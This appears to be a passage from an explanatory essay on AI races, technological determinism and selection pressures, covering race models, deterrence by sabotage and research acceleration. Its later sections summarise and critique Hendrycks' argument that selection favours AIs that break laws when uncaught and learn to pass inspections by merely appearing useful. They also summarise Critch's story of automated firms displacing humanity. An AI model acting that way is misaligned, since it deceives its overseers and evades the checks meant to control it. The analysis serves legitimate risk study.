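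The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant at the usual 0.05 level in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions failed, so a new experiment should test them.

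### How far the game resembles real developers

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking competition caused. Some people might have picked the faster, better-paid option even if they had played alone.

The danger in the game also differed from the one people worry about with AI. A setback cost only the winner her earnings, and a player who lost the race faced no risk, whereas a real disaster could also harm rivals and the public. Developers might take more risks than the players did because others would suffer much of the harm, or fewer because the stakes are much higher than £2.

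Real companies also have to consider regulators, lawsuits and their reputations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change which choices are profitable. A bank that buys an AI system wants one that doesn't lose its customers' money, so a developer that skimps on testing could lose the contract. This pressure works best for faults that customers notice and does little to prevent a rare catastrophe that would hurt people who never bought the product.

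Researchers can't easily fill these gaps by using AI in place of people. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models adopt more extreme policies than people do in the same kind of race game.

### The case for racing

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but still think their side should take part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he thinks China could become competitive once its leaders understand the stakes. If democracies held back, he argues, an authoritarian state might use the technology to conquer others and control its own people completely.

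He also argues for speed on safety grounds. He thinks the greatest danger is a close race in which each side abandons caution because it fears the other will finish first. A democratic alliance with a comfortable lead, he argues, could slow down at the most dangerous moment.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) rejects this conclusion but gives an example of why a government might reach it. Suppose American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider that as bad as losing control of their own, whether or not China keeps control of it. They would then choose to build because the risk is lower.

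The choice to build depends on treating human extinction and Chinese dominance as equally bad. Suppose the officials consider extinction three times as bad, and think a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm from building is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, and the expected harm from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.24, so they should hold back. The claim that a rival will build it anyway also depends on how likely that is, and at 20% the rival probably won't build it.

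Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the claim that a lead lets a developer be more cautious. When capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But if enmity is 1, meaning that developers consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the leader takes full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the ground a rival could gain by skipping all precautions. A smaller lead allows only partial precautions, and the leader must be willing to give up some of its lead to take them.

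Many racers also believe they would be more responsible winners than their rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the Summer 2025 AI Safety Index graded companies on their plans for keeping future AI under control. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI both got an F and a score of zero. The companies did differ, but even the highest grade was too low to be a good reason for wanting any of them to hurry, and the grades are now more than a year old.

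### Why the same premises argue against racing

Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' main premises, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that if these premises hold, a race would be disastrous even for the leading state.

The first danger is war. A weapon that could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent would threaten China's survival, so China would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. China might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres, hoping the war would stay small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

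Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger, and none of them helps the case for racing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would need too much energy, equipment and staff to hide. China might choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Spies make matters worse, because if they can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

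A state that got through all this might still lose control of its AI. Its military advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too suddenly for anyone to catch up, and such sudden improvement would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. Even if the researchers succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

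If all this is right, the race is what Katzke and Futerman call a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. They think a state would do best if neither side raced, whereas a chain in the supermarket example did best by automating while its rival held back. The table uses their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
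| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same and race if it doesn't, though with these payoffs it doesn't need much trust. If the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back, its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) if it races. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

That low threshold depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma again. So the disagreement is mostly about what the winner would get. Officials who think they could avoid a war, control the AI and keep their democracy would value winning more highly than the table does. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest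 against people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful, because those people can least easily dismiss the dangers.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could prevent a race, by leading states to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that predictions of a race can help cause one, since they encourage governments to treat AI as a matter of national defence. This is a serious worry in a trust dilemma, because each side races only if it expects the other to.

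Any agreement would need inspections. A state that learns from them that its rival isn't building a superintelligence has less reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learn how close a rival is to winning, so the result doesn't necessarily count against inspections.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also start from the fear that a leading state would inspire, but they expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from racing to superintelligence. A state that tried would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. The rivals would therefore have strong reason to sabotage the project, and could do so in many ways, from cyberattacks that spoil the AI's training to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues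 call this deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" expresses little faith in a voluntary pause on AI development. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. The paper is just as critical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which a commission that advises the US Congress recommended in 2024, because a giant computing site in the desert would be easy to see from space and easy to attack.

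Deterrence could fail if a state doesn't notice a dangerous project in time, can't decide whether it has crossed a line, or can't do enough damage to stop it without starting a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their limits clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. But an AI project doesn't cross a visible line the way a missile launch does, because the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a more powerful AI in the afternoon.

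Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that officials in an AI race could accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate only a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

Even if deterrence works, it prevents only a sprint for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep competing in other ways, by adopting AI weapons, building chip factories and carefully adding AI to military command. They also warn that an army without AI could not match one with it, so governments would come to depend on automated defence through many small, sensible decisions. Sabotage might stop a rival from building a superintelligence, but it would not keep soldiers and officers necessary.

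### How well do real rivals fit the models?

The scale of investment suggests a serious contest. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that spending on training AI had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Nine years of doubling multiplies a budget by about 500. They describe the largest corporate projects as AI Manhattan Projects already under way, and the original Manhattan Project used 0.4% of US national output. They also expect AI chips to become a basis of national power, as population and wealth have been, so governments would have a reason to compete for them even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

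But heavy investment does not prove a race in the strict sense, which requires companies to give up safety or other goals to be ahead. They also invest heavily when they expect many customers. The models are even harder to apply to governments. Katzke and Futerman wrote at the end of 2024 that most US policymakers wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which is a much looser aim than being first to superintelligence.

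In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a supervising committee on each board. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. He also finds that safety measures can lead laboratories to go faster. If each laboratory in his model used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, it would also raise the share it used for stronger AI from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall, but only from 75% to 54%.

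That result depends on the unrealistic assumption that Gan's laboratories earn nothing from serving customers, and so lose no revenue when they shift computing power to research. Real companies need that revenue, and one that used three quarters of its computing power for research would have little left to sell. This probably makes real developers slower than Gan's, although a company with patient investors could behave more like the model for a while.

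The models' most important assumption is that coming first brings a large and lasting reward. If coming second is good enough, most of the pressure to race disappears. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could keep up without being first. Customers can also switch to a better product that arrives later. In Gan's model, when speed is half as important for winning the prize, laboratories cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 8%.

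### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their views.

Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before, and a 7% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Only the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell as much.

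A catastrophe in this study meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert thinking of the financial loss could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of the deaths. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and each rated only risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do.

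General pessimism among the experts should distort comparisons between the risks less than it distorts each estimate, although different experts rated different risks. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with practical precautions in place, higher than its estimate for the race itself.

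## Does competition fix the path of technology, whatever anyone chooses?

Competition makes it hard to refuse forever a technology that would make rivals much richer or stronger. People have more choice over when the technology arrives and what they do with it. Some writers deny even that, arguing that humanity will invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. If they are right, there is little point in asking firms to build tools for mechanics instead of robot mechanics, or states to slow down.

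Scholars call this belief *technological determinism*, usually as a criticism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe recalls that when he began his doctorate, his department told him it was a straw man that nobody serious defended. The belief is common outside universities. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) observes that specialists mostly study how societies shape technology, while American politicians and engineers talk about AI as an outside force that people can only adapt to.

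### The case that the future is already written

Mechanize, the company that wants to automate the whole economy, openly holds the position that is said to be a straw man. In the October 2025 essay that compared a cleaner's tools with a cleaning robot, Barnett and colleagues liken humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom even if people put up barriers.

Their main evidence is that inventors keep having the same idea at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical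 telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two peoples' ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigation, street grids, money, the number zero, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society eventually finds.

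Finally, they argue that prohibitions fail when a technology offers something unique. Catholic monarchs censored printers but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Countries did hold back nuclear power, but they had coal and gas instead, while nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but they give it little weight because cloning would take decades to bring anyone an advantage.

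The essay argues that AI could raise productivity at practically every task, so a nation that refused it would soon fall far behind. It concludes that full automation is inevitable and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A company hiring people to automate all work benefits if they believe somebody else would do it anyway, which is a reason to check the argument carefully.

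### What simultaneous invention proves

When two people independently invent the same thing, it is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, Americans would have got telephones at about the same time. But Hall and Héroult had much in common. They knew the same chemistry and lived in industrial economies where electricity was becoming cheap and a cheap way to make a light metal would make its inventor rich.

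The same causes, including the prospect of profit, led rival inventors to the same result. If inventors go where the profit is, as models of directed technical change assume, a government could redirect all the rivals at once by changing what is profitable. So simultaneous invention is much stronger evidence against the power of individuals to change technology's path than against the power of taxes and laws.

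The evidence also leaves out inventions that people could have made but didn't, because an idea that nobody had leaves no patent filings to compare. Some gaps were very long. Drago, whose company builds AI to assist individual workers, mentions that after the Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, nothing of similar complexity appeared until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

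### Wheels on toys

Drago's best example comes from the same region that Mechanize uses. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya did build roads, including an almost straight one over sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. *No True Scotland* draws a similar lesson from a collection of premodern cases, and finds that technology has more workable paths than one would naively assume.

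These cases refute the claim that every society finds and uses the most efficient tool. They are weaker evidence against the claim that societies adopt tools that are well worth using in local conditions, which a determinist who believes in incentives could still hold. A llama can climb a mountain path that would stop a cart, so the Incas may have lost little by doing without wheels.

A more serious problem with the comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards is that societies with "roughly the same technologies" can still differ in ways that matter greatly to their people. Both had taxes and street grids, but only the Spaniards had ocean-going ships, steel swords and guns. Those differences, together with disease, determined which society conquered the other.

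### Could any evidence count against the claim?

Drago complains that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues start by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they become possible. Later, when they discuss nuclear power, they limit the claim to technologies with large, quick advantages. If a society then goes without some technology, they can say that its advantages weren't large or quick enough, and if the society adopts it centuries late, they can say that it arrived in the end.

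This is mostly fair. The exception for cloning rests on something observable, how soon a technology brings benefits, but Barnett and colleagues chose that criterion already knowing how cloning had turned out. They could make the claim testable by specifying the size of the advantage and the deadline in advance. For example, they might predict that any technology that doubles an industry's output per worker within ten years will be in use in most large economies within thirty. A few well-documented exceptions would then count against the claim.

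Drago also thinks determinists reveal doubts about their own claim when they recruit. Karl Marx thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and John Calvin preached to people whose salvation he considered already settled. This argument is weaker, since someone can consistently try to hasten an event she regards as certain. Mechanize's admission that the date is not fixed does more damage to the determinist case.

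### Arrival, order and use

The dispute mixes up three claims: that a technology will arrive eventually, that technologies arrive in a fixed order, and that people will use them in a fixed way.

The easiest claim to believe is that competition will eventually bring a technology about, at least if the technology offers large advantages. This claim is also the least informative, because it leaves the date open. If machines able to do every job arrived in 2065 instead of 2035, someone starting work today could have most of a career first.

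The order is fixed where one invention needs another. Nobody could make a telescope before grinding lenses. Dafoe gives an example from AI, where researchers understood important ideas about training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could try those ideas, so the breakthrough was unlikely to come much later either. But he also points out that the seatbelt didn't need the car, so in principle someone could have had it ready before motorists started dying. Drago similarly argues that people can make bigger shields before anyone makes bigger arrows.

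An AI assistant for aircraft mechanics and a robot mechanic don't depend on each other, so in principle either could come first. In practice, both might run on the same general AI model. A company that built the model for one would then already have much of what it needed for the other. That would leave less freedom to choose the order than the seatbelt example suggests, and how people use the model would matter more.

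Individual choices show up most clearly in how technology is used. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Drago cites him as someone who changed history by acting against the pressures on him. Petrov may have had a great deal of influence over whether anyone fired missiles, though he had none over whether they existed. Even Dafoe, who takes determinism more seriously than most scholars, told 80,000 Hours that in a crisis much depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. He gave that as one reason for going to work at Google DeepMind.

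People could stay necessary, in law and in practice, even in a country with machines able to replace them. How long this could last would depend on what the country's rivals did.

### How competition removes choices

In 2015, Dafoe proposed a mechanism, *military–economic adaptationism*, by which every society can choose freely and still help produce a pattern that none of them chose. Opponents of determinism have long argued that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through". Any way of life needs resources to keep going. Nothing about the technology prevents a community from farming without machines or fighting without guns, but if a neighbour adopts both and grows richer and stronger, the community must eventually copy the neighbour or lose its land and trade.

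His main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but it certainly fell far behind Europe in making them. The sea protected it until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Less than ninety years after Perry's visit, Japan was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

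Economic pressure can do the same less visibly. Dafoe borrows an example from the historian Thomas Hughes, who argued that Britain kept small local power stations because they suited its preference for local government. The stations eventually cost too much, and the country switched to a national grid, with war adding to the pressure.

Competition rarely has to destroy anyone to influence what people do, because they try to foresee its effects. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels instead of learning from crashes, and governments reform when they imagine losing a war. People can also imagine a rival who isn't there. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs and Germany's interest in uranium. The Manhattan Project grew out of that warning, although, as Technology and Society points out, Germany never made a sustained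 effort to build a bomb. Fear of competition was enough to start the project, and better information about Germany might have led to a different decision.

### When the mechanism applies

Dafoe thinks that scholars who stress human choice and scholars who stress technology are often looking at different scales. A historian looking closely sees engineers arguing over the shape of a bicycle. Over centuries, societies that process more energy and build taller and faster things tend to replace those that don't. He compares this to the sea, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples but the Moon explains the tides. His mechanism applies to the long-run pattern, and it does little to predict what one company will do next year.

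Competition also limits a country's choices only if its rivals are close and strong enough to matter. Japan was an island, and Dafoe agrees with his interviewer that it would have had far less freedom on the Asian steppe. He adds that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though officials can still win arguments at home by warning that an adversary is getting ahead.

Research on many countries gives some support to the idea that competition fixes the path of technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion. But most states adopt technology invented elsewhere. Pressure to catch up helps explain why a technology spreads, but it explains much less about why the leading state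 developed that technology instead of a different one.

A society's freedom to choose its path also depends on how much growth it gives up by doing so. Suppose a country keeps people in charge of important work, and this cuts its yearly growth from 5% to 4%. After 25 years, a rival that started with an economy of the same size and automated everything would have one 27% larger. Many countries live safely beside neighbours much bigger than that. But if full automation raised the rival's growth to 20%, its economy would be 36 times as large as the cautious country's after 25 years. The cautious country would then be in the position of Japan in 1853, when American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports.

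How much a country loses by keeping humans in a job also depends on the job. A country that kept its judges and priests human would lose little output, while one that kept all its soldiers and weapons researchers human might lose a war. So Dafoe's mechanism threatens people's place in defence and research more than in court, and it does so only if machines are much better at that work.

### Selection beyond human societies

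Dafoe's mechanism resembles natural selection acting on ways of life rather than organisms. Other writers have applied the same reasoning to machines and to whatever might descend from people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. People enjoy music, humour and play, perhaps because these once helped their ancestors to impress mates and allies. A mind that only worked, instead of enjoying such things, might earn more and pay for more copies of itself. Other minds might replace parts of their thinking with standard modules that did the job better, until what remained was efficient but no longer conscious. Evolution could then continue to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating everything people care about.

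Small disadvantages matter in this argument because they compound over a long time. If two minds start equally rich, but the wealth of the one that enjoys music grows at 4% a year and the wealth of the one that only works grows at 5%, the second is about 120 times as rich as the first after 500 years. The music lover is also richer than before, so she is in danger only if the minds that only work take what she has by force, or outbid her for something that nobody can make more of, such as land.

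### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and none of them mentions genes:

- **Variation**: individuals differ from each other.
- **Inheritance**: later individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- **Differential success**: some kinds leave more successors than others.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt AI agents to different purposes, developers reuse the code, data and designs of earlier systems, and customers copy what works. He cites web browsers as a precedent. Users left Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, Microsoft issued Internet Explorer's last version in 2022, and Microsoft now promotes a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

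He then argues that selection favours *selfish* AIs, meaning those that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. In one of many examples from nature, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. This causes about a quarter of cub deaths, and a gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon die out. Hendrycks expects an AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one told "don't break the law", because it has more options.

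Some invented numbers show how quickly this could work. Suppose there are 100 agents. Ninety are strict about the law, and ten are loose and break it when they can get away with it. Each strict agent leaves one copy in the next generation, and each loose one, being slightly more profitable, leaves 1.2. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for the effects of selection. When copies are exact, it says

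change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far looseness and copying go together. In the first generation, the share of loose agents rises by 0.018 / 1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, from 10% to 11.8%. The table shows what happens in later generations, with and without inspectors who withdraw some loose agents in each generation before anyone copies them.

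| Loose agents that inspectors withdraw | Loose share at the start | After 12 generations | After 37 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| One in ten | 10% | 22% | 66% |
| One in four | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |

If companies replaced their agents every three months, 37 generations would take about nine years. Hendrycks imagines AIs that eventually modify themselves hundreds of times an hour, and at that rate 37 generations would take minutes.

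### Is "selfish" the right word?

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that part of his conclusion follows from the definition. He says that an AI which takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent but less understandable successors. By this standard, a combine harvester is selfish too, because it replaces farm workers. The claim that competition favours selfish AIs is therefore partly a claim that cheap automation spreads, which we can already see from automated supermarket tills without an argument from biology.

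The stronger prediction, that competition will favour AIs that deceive people and seek power, doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions. Those conditions allow selection for any trait that gives an AI a competitive advantage. Honesty could spread too if customers could recognise it and would pay for it.

Hendrycks also considers whether people might remain useful for the variety they add, since mixed groups often make better decisions than any one expert. He thinks this may be true at first. Once AIs are better at every kind of thinking, he expects groups of only AIs to do better, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its verdicts. This also depends on the AIs making different enough mistakes from each other. If they all learned from similar data and shared the same blind spots, a person with worse judgment who made different mistakes could still help.

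### An economy that keeps itself going

In the 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how companies could stop needing people without any single machine being to blame. He uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process, such as a war or an economy, that keeps going whichever people or machines carry out its parts. In an economy, for example, if one baker closes, another sells the bread.

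In one of Critch's stories, companies adopt software that advises managers, and soon let it manage staff directly because it does the job faster. Firms with human managers lose business to firms without them. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, until together they can make everything they need. He calls the result a *production web*. Nobody can easily switch it off, because any company that drops out loses its place to another. Over time, the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and clean water, and humanity dies out.

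This goes further than people becoming unnecessary, and the last step is the hardest to believe. The companies presumably still have shareholders, who need drinkable water. If each company's AI did what its owners really wanted, it isn't obvious when the owners would let it poison them. Critch's story could still be right, because each company causes only a little of the damage and most of that falls on other companies' owners, as with the smoke from a coffee roaster. But people have laws against smoke, so the story requires governments to fail as well as markets, or to notice the damage too late. If automation took decades, governments would have many chances to notice.

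The earlier steps are more plausible, because each requires only a manager who wants to keep up with competitors. A web that could run without human workers might appear well before anyone has decided whether it should.

### What could weaken selection

People decide much of what counts as success. Farmers turned wolves into sheepdogs by choosing which animals would breed, and AI customers and regulators could also choose which systems get copied. In the table, inspectors need to catch more than one in six loose agents in each generation, not all of them, because catching exactly one in six cancels the factor of 1.2 (1.2 × 5/6 = 1). Unlike lions, developers can also redesign the offspring. The full Price equation has a second term for changes that happen during copying, and deliberate repairs could outweigh selection in the opposite direction.

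But people can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks points out that *appearing* useful can help an AI spread as much as being useful. If loose agents learned to pass the inspection, inspectors might soon catch one in ten instead of one in four, and the loose share would rise again. People might also let AIs design and approve the next generation of AIs, in which case human preferences would no longer guide selection the way a farmer's preferences guide breeding.

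Another way out is to suspend competition. Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a *singleton*, a single power above all others that could decide which kinds of life prosper. It might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could thwart natural selection, though he calls the degree required unprecedented. The Tokugawa shoguns suspended competition inside Japan for more than two centuries, and it worked until outsiders arrived. An agreement between AI powers would have the same weakness if it left out any country able to build the technology alone.

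Selection also doesn't always leave one winner. Barnett and colleagues note that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes, but Drago answers that spiders have eight eyes and people have two, and that millions of species survive with different strategies. A slower, more human economy could perhaps survive beside an automated one, as bicycles survive beside cars. It would need some land and energy that the automated economy couldn't buy or seize, and protecting them would probably again require laws.

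Cooperation can also succeed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two patient rivals do better by cooperating than by cheating each other, and human societies depend on similar habits of returning favours. Hendrycks doubts that these habits would protect people from AIs. He argues that even a selfish person today needs other people to get anything done, but AIs would eventually not need people. Critch's automated companies cooperate very well with each other, but they would include people only if people still had something to offer, such as legally protected property or votes that a government has to win.

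## Can innovation speed itself up, and why would the pace matter?

Innovation can speed itself up if machines do the research and improve faster than research gets harder. AI now writes most of the code at some leading AI companies, but it is unclear how much this speeds up their progress. The pace matters even if machines can eventually do everything, because people take years to retrain and change laws.

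### Why steady progress needs more researchers

Restrepo's chapter on AGI includes a model of research as well as production. It builds on work by the economist Charles Jones and others in the 1990s. A slightly more general version of its main equation is

growth rate of technology = θ × R^λ / Z^β

where R is research effort, Z is the level of technology so far, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, perhaps because some of them chase the same ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers progress 29% more slowly once technology has doubled.

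With these numbers, a country needs 78% more researchers each time its technology doubles, just to keep growing at the same rate. It can find them for a while by moving people into research from other jobs, but eventually the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. In the long run,

growth rate of technology = λ × population growth / β

so if the population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 1.2% a year. If the population stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

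Research seems to be getting harder. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) cites 2020 work by Bloom and co-authors that found a sharp decline in research productivity. On this account, long-run growth requires people because only people do research.

### What happens when AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research into AI, on a fixed number of chips. Z is now the efficiency of AI software. When it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R grows in step with Z. If we measure both in the same units, the equation becomes

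growth rate of technology = θ × Z^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next one, but if it is smaller, progress slows even though the AI researchers keep getting better. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The eleventh takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.93 times as long as the last | 7.5 years | 6 months |
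| 0.5 | As long as the last | 10 years | 12 months |
| 0.4 | 1.07 times as long as the last | 13.9 years | 24 months |

In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 15 years. That can't happen, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much, however good the software is. So the equation can describe at most the start of an acceleration.

Nobody knows the exponents precisely, but researchers can estimate their ratio from past progress. If growth has been steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For AI software, the usual measure of technology is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that it improves about sixfold a year, doubling every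 4.6 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year.

Research effort is harder to measure. A crude stand-in is the computing power that developers use for their largest training runs, which has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The ratio is then 1.2 with the newer estimate of efficiency, which implies that software progress would accelerate, and 0.7 with the older one, which implies that it would slow down. Counting researchers instead of computing power would raise both ratios, since companies have surely not multiplied their staff 4.5-fold every year. The data probably don't support a confident answer.

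### Why Restrepo finds no explosion

Restrepo lets machines do all the research too, but his economy never explodes. He assumes that λ is 1, that compute grows at a constant rate, and that the compute needed to replace a scientist eventually stops falling. In the long run,

growth rate of technology = growth rate of compute / β

and output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of compute itself. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 0.5, technology improves by 20% a year and output grows by 30%. If machines did production work but technology stood still, output would grow by only 10%. The population could even shrink without stopping growth, because chips have replaced people as the source of ideas.

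An economy that grows at a constant 30% a year doubles in size in under three years, which would be very fast by historical standards. In an explosion, the growth rate itself would keep rising, and Restrepo notes that this would require "an exploding amount of compute".

Restrepo's result doesn't contradict the calculation with fixed chips, because in his long run hardware keeps growing and software has stopped improving. Software could still improve explosively for a few years before reaching that limit. Restrepo also treats the growth of compute as given, so new technology in his model can't speed up the construction of chip factories. If it could, progress would have a second way to speed itself up.

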